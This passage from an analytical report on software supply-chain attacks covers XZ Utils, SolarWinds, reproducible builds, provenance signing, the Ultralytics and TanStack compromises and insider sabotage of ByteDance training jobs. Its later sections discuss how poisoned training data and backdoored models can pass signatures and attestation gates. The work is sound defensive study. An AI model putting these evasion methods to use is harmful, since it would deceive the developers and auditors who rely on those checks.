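That day Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, privately warned Debian and a security list for Linux distributions. He published his findings on 29 March. Freund (2024) explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he had noticed Valgrind errors and SSH logins using a lot of processor time on his Debian test systems over the previous weeks. When he timed a login with a nonexistent username, it took 0.8 seconds to fail instead of about 0.3.

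Freund traced the delay to liblzma, where the backdoor was slowly searching through long lists of function names in memory to find the function it would replace. When he first started sshd by hand, the delay disappeared, because the backdoor checked how the program had started and stayed inactive if there were signs that someone was investigating. Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, compared the processor's activity when the backdoor was active and when it was inactive to find where they diverged. He first assumed that somebody had compromised Debian's package, but then found the extra line in the XZ project's own archive.

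The malicious versions had been available for almost five weeks. They had reached Debian's unstable and testing editions, Fedora's development edition and the Fedora 40 beta, and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which updates continuously. Most of these were pre-release systems. Debian returned to an older version of XZ on 28 March and two days later halted its package builds to reinstall the machines that ran them. LWN judged that Freund had caught the backdoor before anyone exploited it, but cautioned that it was too soon to be sure.

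SUNBURST had gone undiscovered for more than eight months after customers first received it. The administrator who spoke to The Intercept attributed the XZ backdoor's quicker discovery to open source, which let Freund examine the project himself. Freund needed that access once he was suspicious. But anyone could have examined the same archive since 24 February, and Freund looked because he noticed a half-second delay. A faster backdoor might have reached the stable releases that most servers run.

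### The search for Jia Tan

Jones wrote on a Fedora mailing list that "Jia Tan" and "Hans Jansen" were almost certainly not real people's names. James (2024) replied that the same GitHub account had also contributed to libarchive, another open-source library, in 2021. In *XZ Utils Backdoor*, the security writer Bruce Schneier thought the operation's sophistication and patience pointed to a nation state. That is a reasonable guess, though in April 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation's administrator had not yet seen any indication of whether a state, a criminal group or a lone developer was responsible.

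Some people looked for clues in the time zones recorded with Jia's commits. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 676 commits set to a zone that includes China and 14 set to two or three hours ahead of Greenwich. He suggested that Jia lived in China and worked for Israel, and that the 14 commits were especially suspicious. In the same discussion, Hess (2024) objected that Collin had processed many of those commits, which could have changed their timestamps. A later reply by Bachmeyer (2024) quotes Colomar admitting he was wrong about some of the recent dates, which probably came from Collin's own work.

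Collin's notes weaken the theory further. Colomar thought serious work on the attack began around 12 February 2024 because of two large commits from that date. But Collin had asked Jia for those changes the year before, made small edits and committed them under Jia's name by agreement. The Chinese time zone on the other 676 commits is also weak evidence, because it comes from a setting the attacker controlled.

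Collin published clean versions of XZ Utils on 29 May 2024. He still runs the project, and version 5.8.3 came out on 31 March 2026 (Collin, 2026). His article on how the backdoor got into the releases was still unfinished in August 2026.

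## Reproducible builds in Debian and at SolarWinds

Valid signatures did not protect the users of Orion or XZ Utils. Anyone who rebuilds a program on another machine can check whether the distributed file matches the source code, provided two untampered builds produce the same file. Debian's volunteers worked towards such reproducible builds for years and began to enforce them in 2026. SolarWinds set up a private version of this check after its own compromise.

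### How to make two builds match

Projects first have to remove the harmless differences between builds, such as timestamps. SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022) gives the example of the same code built at 12:01, 12:02 and 12:03, which produces three different hashes unless the builder removes the timestamps. The usual fix is a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which gives the build tools a fixed date, often that of the last change to the source, in place of the current time.

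A script that packs every file in a folder can also produce different output on two machines if it takes the files in the order the disk lists them, so the project sorts them by name first. A compiler may record the folder where it found the source, such as /home/anna/wordcount, so both builders use the same path or tell the compiler to leave it out. Different compiler versions can translate the same line into different instructions. The project therefore publishes the exact versions of its tools, and anyone repeating the build installs those.

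Some causes are harder to guess. The patches listed by Reproducible Builds (2024) for a single month include one for a program that ran speed tests on itself while compiling and another for a program affected by the computer's name. Several fixed problems with tasks running in parallel, which also make AI training hard to repeat exactly. Developers find such problems with reprotest, a tool that builds the same source twice under different conditions, such as a different number of processors or a clock moved by 398 days. Another tool, diffoscope, shows where two files differ.

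A rebuilt package's signature never matches the original's, because the rebuilder doesn't have the project's private key. In 2024, developers of openSUSE, another Linux distribution, began comparing packages bit for bit after removing only the signature.

### Debian's rule for new packages

Debian's build servers compile the packages that its users install and save a file for each build listing the tools and libraries used. A rebuilder installs the same versions, compiles the same source and compares the result with Debian's package. The service at reproduce.debian.net does this automatically.

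Since 9 May 2026, Debian has blocked new packages from its testing edition, which later becomes the stable release, if this service can't reproduce them. It also blocks new versions of packages that were reproducible and no longer are. Gevers (2026) announced the rule in *bits from the release team*, about halfway through the development of Debian 14. As announced, the rule doesn't remove packages already in testing that had never been reproducible. In a follow-up message, Gevers invited maintainers who can't fix a package to request an exception, and hoped that the number of exceptions would fall.

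When the rule took effect, 98.29% of Debian's architecture-independent packages were reproducible, according to The Machine Herald's *Debian Starts Blocking Non-Reproducible Packages From Testing* (2026). An AI model wrote that article, so the figure may be unreliable. The figure also excludes packages with code compiled for a particular type of processor. Compiling adds many of the differences described above, so the share for all of Debian is probably lower.

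Debian's reproduce.debian.net recreates the original build conditions as closely as it can. This is an easier test than that of a separate service, which changes the conditions on purpose to find weaknesses. Gevers defends the easier test because it checks what matters to users, whether anyone can reproduce the files they actually install. That seems right for catching a compromised server, but the test is less reassuring about a compromised compiler, because the rebuilder installs the same compiler.

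Rebuilding has already been useful. After the XZ backdoor was discovered, Debian's developers worried that their build servers might have run the malicious version while compiling other programs. Cascadian (2024), in *Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates*, rebuilt some of the latest security updates for the stable edition, and every one matched Debian's copy bit for bit. This was good evidence that the servers had not altered those packages.

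Patrakov (2024) compared a supposedly infected XZ package on Arch Linux, which the backdoor did not target, with its supposedly fixed replacement. The files differed slightly, but the machine instructions in their liblzma libraries were identical, so either both contained the backdoor or neither did. Patrakov concluded that neither did, since the malicious script checked for a Debian or RPM build. He asked others to check his work and credited the Reproducible Builds project with making the comparison easy.

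Rebuilders also find ordinary mistakes. Researchers at the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts set up a rebuilder for Arch Linux and found a security-relevant packaging error that nobody had noticed. It affected 16 packages related to Certbot, a tool that obtains security certificates for websites.

### SolarWinds' parallel builds

Outsiders can't rebuild Orion, which is closed-source, so SolarWinds repeats its builds itself.

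In January 2021, SolarWinds started with a simpler check, tracing each compiled file back to its source files and comparing their hashes with those in the repository. If the hashes came from the files the compiler actually read, this check alone would have exposed SUNBURST, because SUNSPOT gave the compiler a substitute source file.

In July 2021 SolarWinds released the first products from a new build system. It has three parts, which the company calls pipelines:

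- The standard pipeline is the one developers use every day. It builds the software from the company's repository on GitHub.
- The validation pipeline repeats the same build on machines with no internet connection, which very few employees can reach.
- The security pipeline checks proposed code for known weaknesses before it enters the main version.

The standard and validation pipelines sign a record of each step and send it to a shared database, where staff can check whether a given version of the source produced the same files in both. The machines for each task exist only while the task runs, so an intruder could not stay on one for months as the SUNSPOT attackers did.

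SolarWinds' descriptions of the third pipeline differ. The white paper describes it as a set of checks, while Tim Brown, the company's security chief, speaks of a third build in The Daily Swig's *SolarWinds' CISO on the legacy and lessons of Sunburst*. Under either description, at least two builds take place.

The attackers in 2020 came from outside, but SolarWinds also designed the new system to guard against disloyal staff. It considered and rejected two commercial build services, CircleCI and GitHub Actions, because they let developers define every build step in files the developers control. One of its more than 500 engineers could have edited those files to skip a security check. In the new system, developers decide what to build but have no control over how the company validates it. According to SolarWinds' *Secure by Design*, nobody has access to all three environments. Brown says several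 people would therefore have to collude to tamper with a build.

SolarWinds still cannot compare whole installers, because it delivers its products in Microsoft's installer format and two builds of an installer never match exactly. For its database-monitoring product, which is written in Java, the company compares the program files inside the installer and separately records the hash of the whole package. It argues that this is enough because all the code that runs is in those files. But an installer can also run its own commands, so somebody who tampered with the step that builds the installer might escape the comparison.

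Orion customers also have to trust SolarWinds' assurance that two of its builds matched, because they can't repeat a build themselves as Debian users can.

### Why builders need to be independent

Suppose attackers have probability *p* of controlling each builder, independently of the others. Their probability of controlling all *n* builders is then *pⁿ*. If *p* is 0.05 and there is only one builder, they have a 1 in 20 chance of getting a malicious release through. With three builders, the chance is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000, because any builder they don't control will produce a hash that doesn't match theirs.

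Now suppose all the builders use the same compiler, and the probability that attackers have tampered with it is *q*. They succeed if they control the compiler or every builder, so their probability of success becomes *q* + (1 − *q*)*pⁿ*. The table uses *p* = 5% and *q* = 1%.

| Builders | Fully independent | Sharing one compiler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
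| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

With three builders, the shared compiler makes a successful attack about 81 times as likely, and adding more builders cannot bring the probability below 1%. A shared administrator causes the same problem. If attackers have a 5% chance of stealing the password of someone who can alter all three builders, the total probability of a successful attack is 5.01%, about the same as with one builder.

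SolarWinds' separation of access addresses the risk from an administrator but only part of the risk from shared tools. Its pipelines run the same build software, start from the same repository and take outside libraries from one internal store. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Lee McClendon, who led research and development at SolarWinds, said on a webcast that an attacker would have to compromise two environments. That is true of an attack like SUNSPOT, which changed files on one server, but a malicious library in the shared store could reach both environments without a second compromise.

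Adding builders also makes it more likely that attackers control at least one. With three builders, each at a 5% risk, the probability is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Comparing their builds exposes such a compromise as a mismatch, but somebody has to investigate it. If harmless differences cause a mismatch every week, staff will probably stop investigating.

### Testing rebuilds on the two incidents

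openSUSE's maintainer for the Rust programming language argued in a 2024 blog post that reproducible builds have no impact on supply-chain security and take a great deal of work. He reviewed 78 attacks listed by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body, and found only three that reproducible builds might have detected. In 30 of the attacks, somebody had put malicious code into the source before the build. He also thought that rebuilding would have missed the SolarWinds and XZ attacks.

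He is right about SolarWinds only if the rebuild happens on the same compromised server, which would reproduce the compromised program. The repository was clean, so an uncompromised computer would have produced an Orion plugin without SUNBURST.

It is less certain that anyone would have noticed in 2020. SolarWinds' white paper indicates that Microsoft's build tools could not yet produce fully identical files in 2021, so an honest rebuild of Orion would probably have differed from the release too. An engineer would have had to filter out the harmless differences to find the malicious one. The attackers also had stolen logins and more than a year to use them. If the same administrators had run the second server, the attackers might have installed SUNSPOT on both.

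A reproducible-build check would not have caught the XZ backdoor, because anyone who rebuilt Debian's package from Jia Tan's archive would have obtained the same backdoor and a matching hash.

Comparing the archive with the repository could have exposed the altered build script, but not the payload in the test files, because those files were the same in both. Fedele claims in *The XZ Utils Backdoor* that the attacker never committed the malicious code to the repository, but by his own account the test files were there.

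Even the script would have been easy to miss among the archive's usual extra files. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (Josefsson, 2025) calls checking all such files in a distribution hard and boring work. Fedele suggests generating a new archive from a clean copy of the repository and comparing it with the published one. If the generated files normally match, an altered script stands out. The database project PostgreSQL has made its archives reproducible so that outsiders can make this comparison.

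Other developers prefer to remove the extra files. Josefsson's own project, libntlm, began publishing archives that contain only the source. The developer kpcyrd argued that distributions should build from repository snapshots instead of archives with 25,000 lines of ready-made script, and wrote a tool to check whether a Debian or Arch Linux package came from such a snapshot.

The sceptic also repeats an argument by the security researcher Tavis Ormandy that to verify a program by rebuilding it, you first have to build a trusted copy, which you could then simply use. This is a fair point about one careful user, but a few rebuilders can check a package for millions of people who will never compile anything, and by publishing their results they would warn those people if the official package changed.

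### Malka's comparison for NixOS

Julien Malka, a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, proposed a way to catch the XZ backdoor by comparing finished programs. NixOS's developers usually build from GitHub's automatic snapshots of a repository, which a project's maintainer can't alter separately from the repository. NixOS still distributed the malicious version of XZ (Malka, 2025, *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*).

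The cause was a circular dependency. NixOS needs Autoconf to build XZ from a snapshot, but it needs XZ to build Autoconf. The maintainer's archive already contains the script that Autoconf would generate, so NixOS uses the archive to build XZ while it is still assembling its basic tools.

Malka suggests keeping that step and building XZ again from GitHub's snapshot once Autoconf is available. If the extra files in the archive do only what they should, both builds will produce the same liblzma library. A mismatch would be a reason to stop and investigate. No one has to read the extra files, because only their effect on the library matters.

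Malka first compared the libraries built from the archive and the snapshot for a clean version of XZ, and they matched. They also matched for the backdoored version, because NixOS does not use Debian or RPM packages and the malicious script had quit without adding anything. Malka had to set a variable by hand to make the build look like an RPM build to the script. The library from the archive was then 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 for the one from the snapshot, and contained a function that belonged to the backdoor.

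So NixOS would not have detected the backdoor by running this check as normal. Debian or Fedora could have, because the backdoor was active in their builds. The experiment supports the method, but it also shows that the comparison has to be run under the same conditions as the builds that users receive.

The method also depends on builds being reproducible. Malka rebuilt NixOS's basic tools from 17 dates between 2017 and 2023. XZ was reproducible every time, but on 12 of the dates one or two other packages weren't. The same packages tended to remain unreproducible for years, so NixOS could apply the check to the rest.

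A more serious objection is that the attacker could have put everything in the repository, in which case both of Malka's builds would have contained the backdoor and matched. In the LWN discussion *A backdoor in xz*, on the day Freund published his findings, mdeslaur (2024) doubted that anyone would have noticed the malicious code in the repository. He thought people had spotted it easily because the archive and the repository differed. Another reader replied that the attacker presumably left the script out of the repository because a change there would have been more visible.

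The history of the case gives some support to both views. The test files were in the public repository for almost five weeks, and nobody questioned them. But the mismatch wasn't easy to spot either, since Freund was investigating a slow login and found the altered script only after he was already suspicious. In the same discussion, bluca (2024) argued that the purpose of building from the repository is to make code easier to audit, because others can inspect a recorded change but not what a developer adds to an archive on a private machine. A reply pointed out that hardly anyone would seriously review a commit containing a generated configure script.

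Malka's check would therefore force an attacker to put the activating script where other developers might see it and where there is a record of who added it. That would make the attack riskier, but stopping it would still require somebody to read and understand the script.

### Thompson's compiler attack and the answers to it

Malka's two builds also share a tool, XZ, which unpacks many of the source archives that NixOS uses. A malicious XZ from the first build could in theory alter the source code it unpacks for the second, so that both libraries would be infected. Malka considers this possible but extremely complex.

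Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described the best-known attack of this kind in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The C compiler he used was written in C, so each new version had to be compiled with an existing copy. Thompson explained how to change the compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled Unix's login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code could see that change, so he added a second one. Whenever the compiler detected that it was compiling a compiler, it inserted both changes into the result.

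The attacker has to compile this malicious source only once and can then restore the clean source, because the infected binary will add both changes again whenever it compiles the compiler. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in the source of the login program or the compiler. If a hundred people rebuilt the login program with copies of that compiler, they would all get the same hash and the same secret password.

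David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling. It needs the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler with a different origin:

1. Use the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source. The result will contain different machine instructions from the suspect binary, because another compiler wrote them, but it should do the same job.
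2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the new file with the one the suspect compiler produces when it compiles its own source.

The two files in the last step should be identical, because the compilers that produced them should follow the same source code. If they are, the suspect compiler does what its source describes, unless the second compiler contains a matching attack. The second compiler can be slow or have unrelated bugs, as long as the same attacker has not infected both. This is the independence assumption behind *pⁿ*.

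The test also requires a compiler that produces identical output each time. In Malka's experiment, NixOS's copy of GCC, the most widely used open-source C compiler, was not reproducible from 2017 to 2021. The test cannot detect a backdoor in the compiler's published source, because both results will include it.

Bootstrapping avoids the need to trust a large ready-made compiler. Developers start with a program so small that a person can check every byte. They use it to build a simple assembler, which turns basic written instructions into machine code, then use that to build a better assembler and, after more steps, a modern C compiler. Malka writes that the developers of Guix, another Linux distribution, have reduced the starting program to 357 bytes, and that NixOS's developers were adapting it in 2025. People still have to read the source code for every later step, and the first program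 still runs on a processor that somebody else made.

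## Signed provenance records and the Ultralytics compromise

Few users can or will rebuild a program themselves. It is easier for the build server to sign a record of what it did, so that anyone can compare that record with what they expected.

A signature alone shows only that someone with the private key approved a file. That person may be malicious, as with XZ Utils, or unaware of what is in the file, as at SolarWinds.

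A provenance record adds a description of how the file was made. For the word counter, it would give the package's hash, the exact version of the source code, the build instructions and the name of the build service. An installer could then reject a package that someone had compiled on a laptop, even if the signature was valid. But the record is a signed statement, so its value depends on who wrote it and how much of the build they could see.

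### Safeguards against different attackers

SLSA's *Build* defines levels that differ mainly in how hard it is to produce a false provenance record. Level 0 has no requirements. The table also includes the top level for source code, from SLSA's *Source*.

| Level | What it requires | Whom it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A provenance record, which may be unsigned | No attacker, since forging it is trivial; it catches mistakes such as building from the wrong version |
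| Build 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Anyone who alters the package after the build, and people with a lot to lose, such as employees who could be fired |
| Build 3 | A service that also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Insiders, password thieves and other customers of the service who tamper during the build |
| Source 4 | Review of every change to the protected code by two trusted people | One person who adds malicious code alone |

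SLSA's Build level 2 deters only employees, not attackers such as state intelligence services. SLSA says the level may be easy to get around, but doing so requires a deliberate attack, and most employees won't risk their jobs to carry one out.

In-toto, a framework for signing each step of a pipeline, covers more than the build. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step then signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A user's software can check that the files leaving one step are the same ones that enter the next, which should stop someone who alters files between steps or performs a step without permission. In-toto might still have missed SUNSPOT, because its standard tool hashes the inputs before a step starts and the outputs after it finishes, and SUNSPOT swapped the source file in between.

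Sigstore, a public signing service, addresses the problem of stolen keys by using a new key for each signing. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The developer's computer creates the key, the developer logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the key to that account, typically for about ten minutes. The developer then signs the file's hash, submits the signature to a public log and no longer needs the key. A build service can do the same under its own identity.

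The log is a hash tree. Sigstore hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. Changing any entry would change that final hash, so nobody can quietly rewrite the log. Proving that an entry is among 100 million takes only about 27 hashes.

A developer can use the log to discover that somebody else has signed a release in their name, and users can use it to check that they received the same version as everyone else, but these checks only work if someone inspects the log. If an attacker tampers with a file before it is signed, the log entry will look normal.

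### How attackers subverted Ultralytics' releases

Ultralytics makes the YOLO models, which detect objects in images, and a Python library for running and training them. In December 2024 an attacker published four malicious versions of the library on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. These versions installed XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. The malicious code was in the software package, not the model, although TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* describes the model as compromised.

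The attacker used pull requests, which are proposed code changes that anyone can submit to a public project, and so needed neither a job at Ultralytics nor a stolen password. According to Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining*, a GitHub user called openimbot opened two draft pull requests on 4 December. Ultralytics processed pull requests with an automatic script that ran with the project's own permissions. The script copied the name of the proposer's branch (their separate line of changes) into a command without making it safe. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* explains that the attacker could therefore put commands in the branch name and have GitHub's machines run them. Somebody had already reported a similar flaw in another Ultralytics repository.

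The attacker then tampered with the build cache, a store of files that later builds reuse to save time. When Ultralytics next built a release, its normal process loaded the altered files and included the malicious code in the package. The package therefore didn't match the declared source code, and a rebuild without the poisoned cache could have exposed the difference.

A developer warned other users on GitHub the next day that version 8.3.41 was mining cryptocurrency. Ultralytics released a fix, but it was infected too, presumably because the build was still using the poisoned cache. The attacker later published two more malicious versions with an old API token, a long-lived password for uploading packages, which Ultralytics had never cancelled. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues write in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (2024) that the malicious packages were available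 for more than 12 hours. They attribute all four to the compromised workflow, but PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) shows that the attacker uploaded the last two with the token.

The first round of compromised releases carried valid provenance records, and the second had none. PyPI lists the affected versions as 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 but doesn't specify which round each belonged to. BeyondMachines' early advisory, *Ultralytics YOLO11 AI model on PyPI hijacked to inject cryptominer*, lists only 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 and recommends installing 8.3.43, so those two were almost certainly the first round, with the valid records.

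The records and Sigstore's log showed investigators that the first malicious packages had come through Ultralytics' usual release process. This ruled out a stolen upload password and meant the attacker must have changed either the source code or the build. The investigators later traced the malicious code to the cache. For the second round, they found neither provenance records nor matching activity in the source repository, which suggested that the attacker had used the token to upload the packages.

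The provenance records did not protect users, though PyPI's view that "many things went right" is fair as a description of the investigation. Installers did not yet compare a release's record with what the project normally published. That check would have rejected 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, which had no record, but would still have accepted 8.3.41 and 8.3.42.

### The TanStack attack and OpenAI

Attackers used much the same method in May 2026 against TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, some published under the name of the French AI developer Mistral.

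The attackers again started with a pull request and poisoned a build cache, but this time their code also searched the build machine's memory during a release and stole the temporary login that identified TanStack's release process. They used it to publish the packages and get signed provenance records from Sigstore. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) confirms that the records correctly named TanStack's repository, release script and main branch, so a user who checked those details would have found nothing wrong.

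Several news reports claimed that the packages met build level 3. The SLSA project replies that npm, the main store of JavaScript packages, provides records that reach only level 2, and that a level 3 service would have blocked the attack. The project has an interest in defending its top level, but the level 3 rules do forbid both sharing a cache in this way and letting build steps access the signing identity.

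Users must still trust someone at level 3, as SLSA acknowledges. At level 2, they trust every developer who can influence the build. In GitHub's route to level 3, developers call a shared build script instead of writing their own, so users trust whoever controls that script.

TanStack also missed a simpler warning. Both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure because a test had caught a problem, but by then the attacker had already used the stolen login. The SLSA project thinks an alert for packages published during failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes.

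The malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI reports in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the attackers got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could use and stole a limited number of credentials. The repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so anyone who obtained them might have been able to make a fake ChatGPT app with a genuine OpenAI signature. OpenAI replaced the certificates and gave Mac users until 12 June to update.

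OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm and found no malware signed with its certificates, no changes to its published software, and no evidence that the attackers had compromised its production systems or intellectual property. The company did not discuss training systems separately in its statement. After an earlier attack involving Axios, another JavaScript library, it had begun to introduce settings that refuse very new packages. These would have blocked the malware, but the two employees' devices didn't have them yet. The attackers gained some of those employees' access without needing a disloyal insider.

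### Signing a finished model

In 2025, OpenSSF released a tool that uses Sigstore to sign AI models. It hashes every file in the model's folder in a fixed order, combines the hashes and signs the result. The signature binds the exact weights to the publisher's identity. The tool hashes large files in separate one-gigabyte pieces, which is faster.

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed model signing on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Signing Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small 30-gigabyte model from Meta, took 1.5 seconds. Signing the largest version, at 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing. A user has to hash the files again to check them, but checking the signature adds only about six milliseconds.

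These costs are small compared with the cost of training a large model, so they are a poor reason not to sign a finished one. Inconvenience may deter publishers more. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, already let publishers sign uploads with keys they managed themselves, but they did so for fewer than 2% of models.

A signature can reveal that someone overwrote a model's weights after signing, but an employee who tampers with the model before it is signed will still get a valid signature, either by signing it personally or by leaving it for an unsuspecting colleague to sign. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that users cannot learn from a signature how a model was produced or what it does.

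### Committing to the training data

Meiklejohn and colleagues also propose that developers publish a fingerprint of their training data, using a hash tree like the one in Sigstore's log. With four documents, the developer hashes each one, combines the hashes in pairs, and combines the two results into a single root hash. The root commits the developer to that data, because adding, removing or editing a document would change the root. To prove that the third document was included, the developer supplies the hash of the fourth and the combined hash of the first two, and anyone can recompute the root.

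To prove that a document was absent, the developer shows that it isn't at the place in the tree where it would have to be. Developers usually want to keep their data secret, so the full design adds a random number to each document before hashing it and uses a secret key to determine its place. A proof then reveals whether one document is in the set but nothing about the others.

Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and creating or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. The researchers couldn't commit to more entries with the tree held in memory, but they expect that storing it on disk would allow billions. The final Olmo 3 mix is about 39 times larger than their biggest test, so committing to it would take about an hour if the time grew in proportion.

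The root hash binds the developer to a list of documents, but Meiklejohn and colleagues admit that it doesn't show which data the developer used to train the model. An insider could commit to a clean dataset and train the model on a poisoned one.

An insider could also poison the data before the developer honestly commits to it. Every proof would be correct, but an auditor would have to know which document to ask about. Even a suspicious auditor might be misled, because changing one comma gives a document a different hash, and the developer could truthfully prove that the original version was absent. The commitment is more useful after someone has found the poisoned document, since it prevents anyone from deleting it and claiming the dataset never contained it.

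### Records made by hardware

Special hardware could connect the list to the training run. A security chip can hash the software a computer loads and sign the hashes with a key that stays inside the chip. Someone elsewhere can then compare them with reference values, the hashes of the approved software. SLSA's *Build Env Track Basics*, a draft with unfinished definitions, applies this to build servers. The comparison is meant to reveal a compromised build platform, and SLSA notes that even large cloud companies can be hacked.

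For AI, Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest training inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the hardware that even the machine's administrator can't normally read or change. The environment could compute and sign the commitment to the data actually used in training. If it also signed the hash of the finished weights, the record would link the data, code and model. The researchers left this to future work and measured nothing, so it's unclear how much it would slow down a run on a thousand processors.

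If the hardware worked as intended, an insider could no longer list one dataset and train on another, or swap a checkpoint partway through training without leaving a trace. But the record would still be accurate and valid if someone had poisoned the data beforehand, or had gotten malicious training code approved and its hash added to the reference values.

### A gate that checks the records

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes checking these records automatically before anyone trains, fine-tunes or deploys a model. The design uses in-toto statements, signed through Sigstore, that cover the datasets and their versions, the training code, the software environment, the hardware, the logs, and settings such as the random seed. Each statement includes the hash of the model it describes, so nobody can reuse a good model's statement for a different file. A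 second set of claims covers the release, including its file format, any code packed with the weights, and the results of malware scans and basic tests.

An automatic gate checks a model's signatures, scans its files, and then allows, quarantines or blocks it. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model from a public site. The model has no signer and its file format can run code when opened, so the gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. This seems a sensible way to deal with careless or hostile strangers, the paper's main concern.

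Tan and colleagues have not measured how well the gate works. They also accept that scanning the files can't reliably detect subtle backdoors, so the gate would have to rely on the signed claims, which may be false. An employee who both runs a training job and writes its record can leave the poisoned dataset off the list and sign the rest. Even if a separate system writes the record, the employee can poison a dataset that is supposed to be on the list.

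The planned experiments include models with known backdoors, but only to test how the gate responds when their records are incomplete. An authorised insider could submit a backdoored model with complete and valid records.

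## Tampering by staff at ByteDance and xAI

An AI developer's staff already have access to its systems, whereas the attackers at SolarWinds, XZ Utils, Ultralytics and TanStack first had to gain access. Two developers have publicly described cases in which staff misused their access. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for disrupting colleagues' training jobs. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice announced that someone had changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without approval.

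### The intern at ByteDance

Tian Keyu, a graduate student at Peking University, had been an intern with ByteDance's commercial technology team since 2021. The company dismissed him in August 2024 but made a public statement only in October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media. In the statement, quoted in English by Futurism, ByteDance said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. It denied that he had affected its commercial projects or its large models. It also called reports of millions of dollars in losses and more than 8,000 affected graphics processors "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*.

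An internal memo in November dated the tampering to June and July 2024. 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬* reports that, according to the memo, Tian did it because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. Company insiders said it sued because Tian had denied everything, blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading lies about him.

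The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected both the larger claim and the demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. The text of the judgment isn't public, so it's unclear which facts the court accepted. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, relaying a Bloomberg interview, reports that Tian also lost all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs.

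Tian gave his own version on a podcast released on 12 October 2026. He says a newer intern, whom he called A, had been taking other people's share of the processors and shutting down their jobs, and that complaints to the team leader changed nothing. He says he had GPT write a program that stalled or stopped A's jobs, but that he never touched anyone else's experiments. He also says he apologised at a large company meeting in July 2024. He denies blaming another intern, and says he went to the police to find out who was posting about him online.

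A written statement based on former colleagues' accounts then appeared online. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese technology blog 字母榜, compares it with the other two versions.

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long | June and July 2024 | About five times in roughly ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code to attack training jobs | Stalled or stopped jobs by hand | Altered shared training software, killed processes, damaged a model's weights |
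| What it affected | One research project | One intern's experiments | Two projects: LlamaGen (images) and Goku (video) |
| Why | Unhappy with how the team shared resources | To stop A from bullying colleagues | His own project was short of computing power |

Tian admits that he interfered with a colleague's jobs, but everyone involved has an interest in their own version of the rest. ByteDance had reason to play down how much damage an intern could do. The former colleagues' statement appeared days after news that Tian's new company had raised nearly $30 million, and it urged investors to check his record. 凤凰网科技 looked up three people who vouched for the statement by name and found that all three had been interns at ByteDance and two were joint first authors on Goku. They were therefore in a position to know what happened, but their account may still be inaccurate, and no court is known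 to have ruled on their allegations.

The case also casts some doubt on safeguards that rely on employees' fear of losing their jobs, as SLSA's second build level partly does. Tian interfered even though he had a promising career at ByteDance to lose.

### How his colleagues found the cause

According to the former colleagues, Goku's training at first stopped every day or two. Later it could hardly run for two or three hours at a time, and the loss kept jumping. At the worst point, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the jobs around the clock.

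Everyone could see that something was wrong, but for months nobody suspected that a person was causing it. Large training runs crash even without sabotage, and the engineers had to consider faulty hardware, bad data and ordinary bugs. The former colleagues allege that Tian disguised the damage as faults of this kind. They also say he attended the meetings where the team discussed possible causes, and changed his code to avoid whatever they planned to check next.

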